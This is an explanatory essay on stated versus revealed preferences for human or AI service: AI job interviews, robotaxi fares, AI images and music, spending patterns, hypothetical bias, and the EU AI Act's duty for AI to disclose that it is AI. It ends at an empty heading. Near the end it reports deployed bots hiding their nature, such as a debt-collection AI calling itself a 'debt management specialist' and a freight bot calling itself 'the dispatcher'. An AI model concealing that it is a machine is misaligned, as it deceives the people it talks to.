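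There is no sign of worse hires, which leniency alone should have produced. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60.1% of those interviewed by the AI were still employed after a month, compared with 56.5% of the others. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms*, also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. However, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, describes the productivity result as narrower than the other results.

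### Why most applicants chose the AI

Applicants had little reason to think the AI would improve their chance of an offer, since even the firm's own recruiters mostly predicted that it would lead to the same number of offers or fewer. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* lists three other possible reasons for choosing the AI: applicants may have thought it was fairer, wanted a more standardised interview or found it more convenient.

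Convenience mattered because these applicants often apply to several firms at once, and the AI could interview them at any hour. Among people who applied remotely and eventually started a job, the median time from application to interview was about 8 hours with the AI and 12 with a human. The averages were further apart, at 0.56 and 1.93 days, which suggests that some people waited a long time for a recruiter. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), Jabarian calls the AI's availability one of the key reasons applicants chose it.

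The procedure also favoured the AI in remote applications. If applicants didn't reply to the invitation in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked them to choose. An applicant already on the phone with the AI could presumably do the interview right away, while choosing a human meant arranging another call. Of the remote applicants who made a choice, 81.6% chose the AI.

Applicants who walked into a recruitment site offer a better test, because convenience should have mattered less to them than to remote applicants. A recruiter asked them in person which interviewer they wanted, and the human interview would take place face to face. Even so, 69.3% chose to talk to the AI by phone. Some may have wanted to avoid waiting for a free recruiter, and a busy recruiter could have steered people towards the AI.

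Comparing the groups also gives a rough idea of how strongly people wanted a human. About 22% of applicants who were given a choice picked a human interviewer. When the researchers assigned applicants to the AI, about 5% of the recorded interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to it. So most people who would have picked a human seem to have accepted the AI when the alternative was to give up the interview. The 5% may be too low, since it leaves out anyone who avoided the call or hung up without giving a reason.

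People's opinions about AI only weakly predicted their choices. Among applicants who answered a later survey, 77% of those who expected AI to affect them positively at work had chosen the AI interviewer, as had 65% of those who expected it to affect them negatively. Someone may think AI threatens their livelihood and still find an AI interviewer easier to deal with.

Unlike a shop assistant or a helpline, an interviewer also judges the person they are talking to, so applicants who fear prejudice have an extra reason to choose a machine. In the survey, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a human. Only 14% of the people invited completed the survey, so the exact rates are uncertain.

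Every applicant knew that a person would make the hiring decision even if they chose the AI interviewer. People may want a human most for that part of hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies in which applicants reacted better to an employer when a human manager reviewed the AI's rejection. The 78% is evidence about who applicants want to ask the questions, and they might have chosen differently if the AI had also made the decision.

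The researchers report no conflict of interest during the study. After it ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment firm.

### When employers read something into the choice

Applicants who chose the AI scored lower on the firm's tests. They averaged 3.14 out of 6 in English and 47.5 out of 100 in analytical skills, compared with 3.37 and 49.8 for those who chose a human. An employer who notices this pattern can treat the choice as information about the applicant.

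In a hypothetical example, half of all applicants are strong, and 70% of the strong ones and 86% of the weak ones choose the AI. Overall, 78% choose it, as in the experiment. But strong applicants make up 68% of those who choose a human and only 45% of those who choose the AI. An employer who knew nothing else about two applicants would prefer the one who chose a human.

Once applicants realise this, some will change their choice. A strong candidate who would rather talk to the AI at midnight has a reason to wait for a recruiter in order to look confident. The share choosing humans could then rise without anyone liking human interviewers more, and a researcher who treated the choices as preferences would wrongly report growing demand for human contact.

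In a follow-up, Jabarian and Pëllum Reshidi used data from the experiment to model three situations. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, if employers ignore which interviewer an applicant chose, applicants gain and employers lose, because applicants pick the interviewer who makes them look better. If employers use the choice without applicants knowing, employers hire more accurately, which helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones. If both sides understand what the choice conveys, employers and strong applicants gain slightly, while weak applicants do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

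In the experiment, recruiters handling remote applications couldn't see whether an applicant had chosen the AI or the researchers had assigned it. Recruiters at the walk-in sites knew, because they had asked the question. But how to interpret the 78% depends on what applicants thought recruiters knew. Even applicants who thought their choice was secret could have picked the interviewer they expected to impress more, rather than the one they would enjoy talking to.

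### Jobseekers who stay away

When applicants choose between two interviewers, the results leave out people who never apply. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes a field experiment in which researchers varied what they told 4,562 jobseekers about how they would be matched with employers. Participation was about a quarter lower when the researchers disclosed that AI would do the matching than when they said humans would or said nothing.

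The group that heard nothing behaved like the group told about humans, so the difference is a penalty for AI rather than a bonus for humans. But the experiment concerned jobseekers' expectations of competition, and a jobseeker may stay away because they expect AI matching to bring in more rivals, even if they have no objection to dealing with a machine.

Some automated hiring is also unpopular for good reason. In an asynchronous interview, applicants record their answers without a live interviewer. *The Unintended Effects of Recruitment Technology* found that adding such a stage deterred 44% to 53% of applicants from continuing, compared with no screening. That effect includes the nuisance of an extra step, so it doesn't measure dislike of machines alone. But it suggests that the voice agent was popular partly because it could hold a conversation.

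### Paying more for a car without a driver

If passengers valued a human driver and nothing else differed, a driverless taxi would have to charge less. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has charged more. Obi, a ride-hailing app, collected nearly 90,000 ride offers in San Francisco in the spring of 2025, and EVMagz reports the average fares. TaxiPoint reports Obi's median fares for the following winter:

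| Period | Waymo | Uber | Lyft | Waymo above Uber | Waymo above Lyft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to April 2025 (average) | $20.43 | $15.58 | $14.44 | 31% | 41% |
| November 2025 to January 2026 (median) | $17.25 | $14.94 | $12.99 | 15% | 33% |

Averages and medians aren't directly comparable, but Obi also says that Waymo's premium over its rivals has narrowed to between 12% and 27%. Waymo lowered its prices, and Uber and Lyft raised theirs. Uber and Lyft fares are also an unsteady benchmark, since Consumer Reports found that the two companies quoted very different prices to volunteers who booked identical rides at roughly the same time.

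These are the prices companies offered, and they don't measure how many people accepted. A passenger who paid $4.85 more for a Waymo in 2025 valued the ride as a whole at least that much more than an Uber. But a company with few cars only has to attract the keenest passengers. If Waymo could provide only one ride in ten, it could charge a high price even if the other nine passengers would have paid extra for a human driver.

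Companies also choose prices for reasons other than current demand. Tesla's robotaxi service had a median fare of $7.39 in the same winter, less than half of Waymo's. Passengers' feelings about drivers can't explain a gap between two robotaxi services. A new company may charge little to win customers, and an established company may charge a lot because it can't yet serve everyone.

Waymo passengers are also paying for several things besides the absence of a driver. EVMagz quotes an Obi executive who attributed passengers' willingness to pay more partly to novelty, which should wear off. InBusinessPHX's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo's Entry into the Rideshare Market Released* describes a company betting that people will pay for comfort and safety. Someone who takes a Waymo because they think it is less likely to crash is buying quality, and might choose an equally safe human driver.

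Some passengers may choose a driverless taxi for privacy. Axios' *Uber riders might find no one in the driver's seat* (2025) suggests that they may not feel like talking to a chatty driver and may enjoy having the car to themselves. In that case, they are paying for the absence of a person, so their human premium for taxi rides is negative, though it may not be for other services, such as seeing a doctor.

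The price difference is also smaller for passengers who tip their Uber drivers. With a 15% tip, the average Uber ride in spring 2025 would have cost about $17.92, which cuts Waymo's extra cost from $4.85 to $2.51. At the winter's median fares, the same tip would have brought the Uber ride to $17.18, seven cents less than the Waymo.

Surveys by the same app add little to the evidence from fares. InBusinessPHX reports that 70% of people who had used Waymo preferred it to Uber or Lyft, but the people who tried it first were probably those who liked the idea. In another 2025 result, 42.7% of all respondents said they would pay a premium, which is a stated preference.

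### The same fare with or without a driver

Uber's *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026) explains that a passenger who requests an ordinary ride in those cities may be offered a Waymo at the same fare. If they decline or don't respond, Uber sends a human driver. Because the fare is the same, the share who accept would be better evidence of passengers' preferences than any comparison of fares, although the car and the expected wait may still differ.

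Even that share would need careful interpretation. Passengers can't request a Waymo directly, but Uber lets them raise their chances of getting one by changing their settings. Enthusiasts therefore receive more of the offers, which raises the acceptance rate. Treating no response as a request for a human lowers it, because passengers who had put their phones away are counted as refusing the Waymo.

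Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in October 2024 that half of the riders Uber offered an autonomous car answered "no thank you" (Fortune, 2024). This is the only acceptance figure from him in this evidence, and it is old. He presented the refusals as a problem of trust and safety. If he was right, many came from people who doubted the car, and these should become rarer as passengers gain experience with it, while refusals by people who enjoy a driver's company should persist.

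More recent evidence from Los Angeles fits the idea that passengers are switching. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports data from the analytics company Gridwise showing that ride-hailing drivers there have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. A comparison over time can't separate Waymo's effect from other changes in the city, such as in the number of drivers or the demand for rides. Rides from Zoox, another driverless taxi company, could also cost more than an Uber, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026).

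### Labelled pictures for sale

Stock images offer a closer look at how buyers respond when AI products enter a market. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) describes a study by Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam of more than 3.2 million images from 62,000 sellers on a large online platform. The platform began accepting AI-generated images in December 2022 and required sellers to label them. It kept AI images out of markets intended mainly for editorial use, so the researchers could compare markets with and without them.

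In the markets that allowed AI, 78% more images arrived each month and total sales were 39% higher. Purchases of images made without AI fell, and the number of artists working without AI dropped by 23%. Goldberg and Lam conclude that buyers treat AI images as substitutes for human ones. The AI images were labeled, so buyers could have avoided them.

Many buyers evidently didn't want to avoid AI images enough to pass up a suitable picture. But a buyer who would pay more for human-made images might still choose an AI image of a lighthouse because it shows the building from the right angle. The study found that AI images added variety, which makes a close match more likely.

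Sales also depend on how many images of each kind are on offer. If half of the pictures in a search are AI-generated, buyers who don't care about the source will buy AI images about half the time. To find out whether buyers favour or avoid AI, a researcher needs to compare AI's share of purchases with its share of the images buyers saw, which depends on how the platform ranks its results. A fall in sales of human images could also be partly due to artists leaving the platform, which would give buyers fewer human images to choose from.

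The buyers were also customers such as bloggers who needed an illustration or businesses that needed a picture for a pamphlet. They wanted pictures for practical use, more like Granulo and colleagues' anatomy poster than a painting for the living room. Their choices are therefore a poor guide to what people would pay for art they mean to keep.

### Songs that few people hear

Music streaming seems to show the opposite. Deezer reports that fully AI-generated tracks make up a large share of its uploads but only 1% to 3% of streams.

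AI music's small share of streams does not show that listeners reject it. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so most listeners never come across them unless they search. The upload share also counts only new tracks, whereas the stream share includes decades of older music by famous artists. New songs by unknown human musicians may get few streams too.

The 1% to 3% share of streams overstates how much people listen to AI tracks. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically to collect royalties without real listeners. If 85% were still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks would be 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

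Deezer could measure demand by recommending AI tracks to a random group of listeners, with and without labels, and recording how often they skip them. Deezer also lets users filter AI music, and the number who do so would also help measure demand, although they give up almost nothing by using the filter.

### Starbucks hires people back

Starbucks is a rare case of a large company that moved away from automation and gave customers' wishes as the reason. According to Imas, the economist who ran the art-print auctions with Mandel, the company automated more of its coffee-making and tried to run with fewer workers to improve its margins. It later decided this was a mistake, rolled back some of the automation and hired more baristas for each shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that "small details and hospitality drive satisfaction".

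This is the company's own explanation, and it covers several changes at once. Niccol said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and comfortable seats had persuaded more customers to stay. Only the notes depend on a person, and some customers may come for the seats. Extra baristas also shorten the queue, so a chain that had cut too many staff would benefit from hiring even if its customers didn't want to talk to anyone.

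The company could separate these reasons by adding the same number of workers to randomly chosen shops, at the counter in some and out of sight in others. If drinks arrived equally fast but only the visible workers brought customers back, human contact would be the more likely explanation. Without such a test, the reversal is good evidence that this automated service was worse for business than the service that replaced it, but not that customers will pay for human contact itself.

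### Spending by richer households

Imas uses Starbucks to introduce a larger prediction that, as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more of their money in what he calls the relational sector, where the human is part of what the customer values. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and hospitality staff, as well as artists and craftspeople.

The argument depends on income elasticity, which measures how fast spending on something grows compared with income. If it is above one, people spend a larger share of their budget on that thing as they get richer. Automation lowers prices, which makes people richer in real terms, and they then shift their spending towards things with a high income elasticity. The opposite happened in farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, because people didn't want to eat proportionally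 more as they got richer.

Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, whom Imas cites, attribute more than 75% of such historical shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Imas expects demand for human services to have a high income elasticity, partly because people want what others can't have. That desire is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison with others, and his auctions suggest that human-made things meet it better than AI-made ones.

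His evidence on households comes from the US Consumer Expenditure Survey for 2022. The richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education, so these took up a larger share of the richest households' budgets. For example, suppose a poor household spends $1,500 of its $30,000 budget in restaurants, or 5%. A household with 4.3 times the budget would spend $129,000 in total. If it spent six times as much in restaurants, that would be $9,000, or 7% of its budget.

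Joachim Hubmer, whom Imas also cites, finds the same tendency more generally. Richer households devote a larger share of their spending to goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce.

But spending on labour-intensive services isn't the same as demand for human labour. Rich parents who pay for a private school may want good teaching, which until recently only people could provide. The survey records what households bought when no machine offered an equivalent, so it can't show whether they would keep paying for a human teacher if an AI taught equally well for a tenth of the price, which is the situation Imas wants to predict. His Starbucks example is closer to that situation because a machine can make the coffee, but the reasons for the customers' behaviour are unclear.

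The economist Philip Trammell raises a different objection in a reply to Imas. Comparing rich and poor people today shows how spending changes with income when the range of goods is fixed, but technology also creates new goods. Trammell writes that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and that people today are hundreds of times richer than people were then. Yet performers receive almost none of total spending, presumably because inventors have created so many other things to buy. AI could speed up the creation of new goods.

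Imas partly accepts the point by limiting his claim. He predicts only that the relational sector will absorb a growing part of spending and remain a substantial part of the economy. In support, he points out that billionaires still buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food, although they can afford anything a machine makes. He doesn't predict that workers as a whole will receive a larger share of national income, and he notes that in Hubmer's research technology has pushed their share down even while rising incomes favoured labour-intensive services.

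Trammell answers that billionaires' budgets are a poor guide to spending in a future with different goods. Someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income might have spent much of it on servants and musicians, but nobody could have predicted from that how an American with $40,000 a year would spend it in 2026.

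## Why statements and choices disagree, and when a choice shows what someone wants

The job applicants who chose an AI interviewer and the passengers who paid extra for a Waymo could truthfully have told a pollster that they prefer dealing with people. Suppose a bank customer would pay $3 extra to talk to a human agent instead of a machine. The machine answers at once, but the queue for an agent takes 20 minutes, and she would pay $6 to avoid the wait. The two services are otherwise equally good, so she chooses the machine, even though she would prefer the agent if the waits were equal.

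| Situation (invented) | Value of having a human | Value of the time the machine saves | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question, equal waits | $3.00 | $0.00 | Human |
| Real call, 20-minute queue | $3.00 | $6.00 | Machine |
| Real call, 5-minute queue | $3.00 | $1.50 | Human |

A bank customer truthfully tells a pollster that she prefers humans, then picks the machine when she phones the bank. Her answer and her choice are consistent because the survey question assumed equal waiting times, but on the phone she would have to wait longer for a person. At 30 cents a minute, she would wait up to ten minutes for one. If the bank hired enough staff to cut the queue to five minutes, she would choose the human without any change in what she wants.

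A researcher could measure how much of a real gap has this innocent cause by offering callers a human and a machine that both answer immediately. If about as many callers then chose the human as said they would, the original gap came from comparing different things. Some gaps would remain even in a like-for-like comparison. Abel and Johnson's readers offered the same amount for the same story under either label, including those who said they would pay more for human writing.

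### Overstating what one would pay

One possible cause is hypothetical bias, which affects only answers about money. It could affect the 42% of people in Kinsta's poll who said they would pay extra for a real person, but not the 85% who told AnswerConnect that they preferred one, because they named no price they could have overstated.

Economists measure the bias by dividing the average amount people say they would pay by the average amount they actually pay for the same thing. A ratio of 1 means no bias. Several teams have pooled these comparisons in meta-analyses, beginning with John List and Craig Gallet in 2001. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues) included only studies that used the same method to obtain both amounts. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covered the most studies, and *In surveys, people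 say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) reports Penn and Hu's overall result. Two later analyses are *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) and *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020).

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Stated amount divided by real amount |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 studies | Average about 3 |
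| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 comparisons | Average 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu, in Crane | 132 studies | Average almost 2 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 studies, 462 comparisons | Average 2.11, median 1.41 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies of consumer goods, 115 comparisons | Average 1.21 |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few comparisons produced very large ratios. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the ten largest ratios average 10.3 and the other 73 average 1.54. An overstatement of 20% to 40% is therefore a better guess for a typical product than a doubling or tripling.

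The bias also seems to be greater for larger sums. Murphy and colleagues' simplest model predicts almost no overstatement when people say they would pay $10, but predicts that people who say $32.50 would pay only half that. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more bias for more valuable products. People may therefore exaggerate more about what they would pay for a human lawyer than for a human-written story.

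Researchers can reduce the bias by changing the question. Crane reports that Penn and Hu found that warning people about overstating cut the bias by 41%. Stressing that honest answers matter cut it by 95%, and asking people how certain they were cut it by 99%. It is less clear whether having people choose among priced products, instead of naming a price, helps. Murphy and colleagues found less bias with choice questions, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found about ten percentage points more bias when researchers worked out the price indirectly from such choices.

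None of these ratios can correct a stated human premium, because the premium is a difference between two prices. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, shows that the average overstatement of a price doesn't reveal how far people overstate a difference between prices. In this invented example, people overstate the average price by the same 37% in both hypothetical cases:

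| Average willingness to pay (invented) | Real payment | Hypothetical, case A | Hypothetical, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item with a "human" label | $4.20 | $5.70 | $6.10 |
| Same item with an "AI" label | $4.00 | $5.50 | $5.10 |
| Average of the two | $4.10 | $5.60 | $5.60 |
| Human premium | $0.20 | $0.20 | $1.00 |

In case A, people add $1.50 to both prices, so the premium is correct. In case B, they exaggerate more for the human's work, and the stated premium is five times the real one. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to randomize both the label and whether payment is real, then compare the premiums with and without real payment. Abel and Johnson varied the label but not whether payment was real, so we can't tell from their result how much a hypothetical question would have inflated the premium.

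Fitzgerald re-analysed three experiments that varied the stakes together with some other treatment. The bias in the average answer often poorly predicted the bias in the treatment's estimated effect, and sometimes had the opposite sign. A survey can therefore give a roughly correct price for a service but a badly wrong estimate of the human premium.

### Image, ignorance and missing options

People may also say they prefer humans because it sounds kinder. Survey researchers can test for this with a list experiment, which lets people admit to an opinion without anyone knowing that they hold it. Half of the respondents see three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus "I would rather deal with a machine than a person". Everyone reports only how many are true of them. If the first group averages 1.4 and the second averages 1.8, about 40% agree with the extra statement.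 If only 15% agree when an interviewer asks them directly, about 25% of respondents are hiding their view to look good.

This motive can affect choices too. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) point out in *How are Preferences Revealed?* that people sometimes act, as well as speak, to send a signal. In the Philippines, politeness may be one reason fewer applicants chose the AI when they had to tell a recruiter their choice in person.

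People who want a human may also fail to choose one because they can't tell whether their provider is human. If so, telling a random half of customers should move that half's choices towards what they say they want. Telling Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers how each game was made hardly changed their offers, so ignorance doesn't explain the missing premium there. Disclosure had a large effect on the loan customers Luo and colleagues studied, but those customers had no human to switch to.

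Wrong beliefs about quality can distort both statements and choices. People may say they want a human because they wrongly expect the machine to misunderstand them, or choose the machine because they wrongly expect it to be accurate. Researchers could let people use both services and then repeat the survey question and the choice. If mistaken beliefs caused the gap, the answers and choices should move closer together. People who want human contact should still want it after finding that the machine is just as good.

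Beshears and colleagues give more weight to what people choose after they have had time to learn. They cite evidence that new credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and that paying a fee makes a person a third less likely to pay it again the next month. The early fees mostly reflect mistakes. By the same reasoning, the choices of people who have used an AI service many times deserve more weight. But a company can't simply survey its regular chatbot users, because customers who disliked the chatbot may have left.

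Finally, customers may not have the option of a human. If a bank closes its telephone lines, every customer who contacts it will use the chatbot, even if most of them would have paid to speak to a person. The bank could measure this demand by reopening a line for randomly chosen customers and telling them the price and the wait. If few of them used it, the lack of a human option would not explain why their behaviour differs from their survey answers.

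### Buyers and citizens

Even a fully informed customer with every option open may buy the machine service and still vote to protect human jobs. For example, 10,000 people in a town might use the same phone company. Keeping the company's human call centre would cost each customer $5 a year, and each would willingly pay $8 a year to preserve the town's call-centre jobs.

If only one customer pays for the human service, she loses $5 and preserves about a ten-thousandth of the jobs, which is worth less than a tenth of a cent to her. If a rule makes everyone pay, she still loses $5, but the jobs are preserved, which is worth $8 to her. She is therefore right to buy the cheaper machine service and also vote for the rule. Her purchase shows what she wants given what everyone else does, while her vote shows what she wants everyone to do.

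The philosopher Mark Sagoff makes a more radical argument in *The Economy of the Earth*, where he describes asking students about a plan by Disney to build a ski resort in a Californian wilderness. Many would have enjoyed visiting the resort and few wanted to visit the wilderness, yet nearly all of them opposed the plan. Sagoff argues that they were judging what the country ought to do, which calls for reasons rather than a price, and were not reporting a second, stronger desire that an economist could add to the first. *Four Dogmas of Environmental Economics* (Sagoff 1994) counts among the dogmas of economics the claim that market choices reveal preferences and the assumption that people always choose what they expect to benefit them.

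On this view, the $8 in the example is already a mistake. A voter who thinks a court should never leave a defendant to a machine isn't saying how much she would pay to avoid it. The Americans in the Johns Hopkins survey who wanted a legal right to a real person may have been making the same kind of judgement. If so, their behaviour as customers can't refute it.

*Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* (1994) accepts many of Sagoff's arguments but disputes the division into two roles. It argues that the real conflict is between values shared within a culture, such as protecting nature and enjoying consumption. Likewise, a person can care about both human jobs and cheap, quick service, and she has to weigh them against each other both when she votes and when she shops.

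A vote can also be insincere. One vote among 10,000 almost never decides the outcome, so a voter, like a survey respondent, can support the generous option at almost no expected cost to herself. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking small groups to vote on a binding rule that would raise the price they pay. People who bought the machine service when choosing alone but voted for the human one in such a group would show that they want different things as buyers and as citizens.

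### From choices to preferences

Samuelson's original theory left motives out. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has revealed a preference for the first. The theory then predicts that she won't buy the second basket when she can still afford the first. An economist can test this prediction against a list of purchases and prices without asking her anything.

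The check only works if the economist describes the options correctly. The bank customer who takes the machine when the queue for a human is 20 minutes, and the human when it is five, looks inconsistent if the economist records only "machine" and "human". Recording the waiting time as well removes the inconsistency, because a human in five minutes and a human in 20 minutes are different options.

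Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected in the 1970s that people don't always choose what they would enjoy most or what serves them best, because they also act out of duty, loyalty or good manners. A shopper may keep going to the human cashier because she feels she owes it to him, though she would find the self-checkout more pleasant. Her choice is deliberate, but an observer would be wrong to conclude that she enjoys the conversation.

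The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices depend on beliefs as well as desires. Romeo could have lived with Juliet, but he drinks poison because he believes she is dead, not because he prefers death to a life with her. An observer can infer what a person wants from her choices only by assuming something about her beliefs. Two customers may both accept help from a chatbot, one because she likes machines and the other because she thinks it is a person.

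Beshears and colleagues try to use choices as evidence of what people want while allowing for mistakes. They distinguish revealed preferences, which fit what people do, from normative preferences, which represent people's actual interests. They name five conditions under which the two are more likely to differ: people accept a default passively, the decision is complex, they have little experience of it, someone is marketing to them, or the costs and benefits come at different times.

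Defaults can make a large difference to what people choose. At four American companies, between 25% and 43% of new employees had joined the retirement savings plan after six months when they had to sign up. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. Most of these workers can't have had a firm preference about joining. A company that sends every caller to a chatbot unless they ask for an agent will likewise find that many callers stay with the chatbot, even if they have no firm preference for it.

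The timing of costs and benefits matters because waiting for a human costs time now, while a better result may come later. To adapt an example from Beshears and colleagues, suppose that waiting for an agent costs a customer $4 worth of time and that the agent's better handling of her complaint will be worth $6 a month later. She gives anything that isn't immediate half of its full weight. Her net gain from waiting, as she sees it, is then

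- the day before the call: −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1, so she plans to wait for the agent;
- when the queue begins: −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, so she takes the machine.

The phone company sees only the second decision. A survey the day before would have recorded the first, and would not obviously have been wrong. This is one reason Beshears and colleagues want economists to give some weight to what people say they want. They also recommend asking people how confident they are in a choice, and trusting the choice more when they are confident. If the kinds of evidence conflict, they think governments should let the individual decide.

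Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, stay closer to Samuelson. They define what is better for a person by what the person chooses, without looking for true interests behind the choices. Their central rule is that one option is better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If the person sometimes picks each, the analyst has to accept that the evidence doesn't settle which is better.

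To apply the rule, an analyst has to separate features of the options from features of the situation in which someone chooses. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else makes the choice for that person. A red car is still red if a planner picks it for the buyer, so its colour is a feature of the option. A default that nudges the buyer towards one car affects her only if she chooses for herself, so it is a feature of the situation. By this test, whether the agent is human is a feature of the service, while the button a website has already ticked is part of the situation.

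Suppose a customer keeps whichever option is the default, machine or human, but picks the machine when a website makes her choose with nothing ticked. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, neither option is better for her when all three situations count. They allow an analyst to remove some situations from the evidence, such as those that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker", and call this pruning. If the analyst can justify removing the two situations with defaults, the machine is better for her. But an analyst who prunes every choice that looks unwise will end up imposing their own taste.

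### Buying from a bot without knowing it

Purchases from the undisclosed loan bot show that customers wanted the loan on those terms from whoever they thought was calling. They don't show how customers felt about dealing with a machine, because even someone who minded a great deal, not knowing the caller was one, would have said yes.

Bernheim and Rangel's definitions lead to the same answer, because they define a person's options partly by the information available to her. These customers had the option of renewing through this caller, not through a caller they knew was a machine. A customer could consistently accept the first option and refuse the second. If the bot had claimed to be human, there would also be a case for excluding the purchase entirely as evidence of what the customer wanted, because the seller would have misled her about what she was choosing.

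The purchases may not show even that customers wanted the loan, because they meet several of the conditions that Beshears and colleagues warn about. A company was marketing to the customers, they had about a minute to answer, and borrowing brings money now and repayments later. The company, not the customers, chose the caller.

Customers who refused a disclosed bot did not necessarily show what they wanted. Software rated the undisclosed bots as highly as proficient workers, so a customer who refused because she expected an incompetent machine was also acting on a false belief. Disclosure corrected her belief about the caller's identity but may have made her belief about its ability less accurate. A more informative experiment would also tell customers how well the machine performs.

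### Choosing an AI interviewer knowingly

In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 78% of applicants chose an AI interviewer over a human one. They knew which was which, they had to state a choice, and a job depended on the interview. Their decision is therefore much stronger evidence of people's willingness to deal with a machine than a purchase from an undisclosed bot is. Since they knew they were choosing an AI, anyone who wants to explain the choice away has to find a mistake in what they believed about the two interviews.

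Some applicants may have made such mistakes. Few had probably been interviewed by an AI before, so many were guessing what it would be like. Asking people who had experienced both kinds of interview to choose again would show whether the preference lasts. Some applicants may also have chosen the AI because it was available immediately, but would have chosen to wait for a recruiter if they had decided a day earlier.

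Observers can read too much into even a well-informed choice. Like the bank customer, the applicants compared two whole packages, so their choice doesn't show that they would prefer a machine on equal terms. The choice also covered only their own interview, so it doesn't show what rules they want for employers. An applicant who chose the AI so that she could interview at midnight may still want a law requiring every employer to offer a human interviewer.

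## What disclosure laws require

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required a voice agent that phones a customer to say at the start of the call that it is an AI, even if the customer doesn't ask. Some American laws apply only when a customer might mistake the machine for a person, when the customer asks, or when the seller intends to deceive. These differences matter when a bank's voice agent calls a customer to offer a loan renewal, as in the calls Luo and colleagues studied, and the customer never asks whether the caller is human.

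A duty to disclose AI doesn't include a right to reach a human. If a bank's automated caller tells a customer that it is a machine, she can hang up, but the bank doesn't have to offer her a person instead.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains the European disclosure rule. Its first paragraph, quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, requires providers to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". The paragraph exempts systems that are obviously AI. It also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, unless the public uses them to report crimes.

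A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. A bank that builds its own voice agent is the provider and must make the agent identify itself as an AI. If the bank rents a finished agent from a software company, the software company has that duty, even if it is outside the EU, as long as people in the EU receive the calls.

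The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the rule. It covers only direct, two-way exchanges with an AI, so a human agent who uses an AI tool to help word a reply doesn't have to mention it. But a company can't avoid disclosure just because its staff could step in. If a service mixes AI and human replies, the company must tell customers which replies come from the AI, unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them. An AI agent that books, negotiates or buys for someone must also disclose whom it is acting for.

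The Commission expects an AI system to begin a phone call with an explicit spoken statement, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A tone isn't enough, and neither is the word "assistant" alone. One announcement is usually sufficient, but the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as financial advice or conversations with vulnerable people. The system must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused.

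Several calls in the field experiments would fail this test. The debt-collection AI that called itself a "debt management specialist" when borrowers asked what it was would clearly break the rule. The freight bot introduced itself as AI customer service and then as "the dispatcher", which could confuse a driver enough to require a second disclosure. Luo and colleagues' late disclosures would also be unlawful, because Article 50 requires the information by the first interaction at the latest. The AI Act exempts systems used only for scientific research, but the exemption wouldn't cover a bot that also makes real sales for a bank.

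The exception for obvious cases is narrow. It depends on whether a reasonably well-informed and observant member of the likely audience would realise they were dealing with an AI, and the Commission wants "almost no doubt left" in that person's mind. People may know that chatbots exist without recognising one when they meet it. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, while a chatbot on a company's help desk does not. A robotic voice makes it more obvious that a caller is an AI, but the bank's agent should still announce itself because the bank's customers may include elderly or disabled people who would not recognise it.

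### Marks for machines and labels for people

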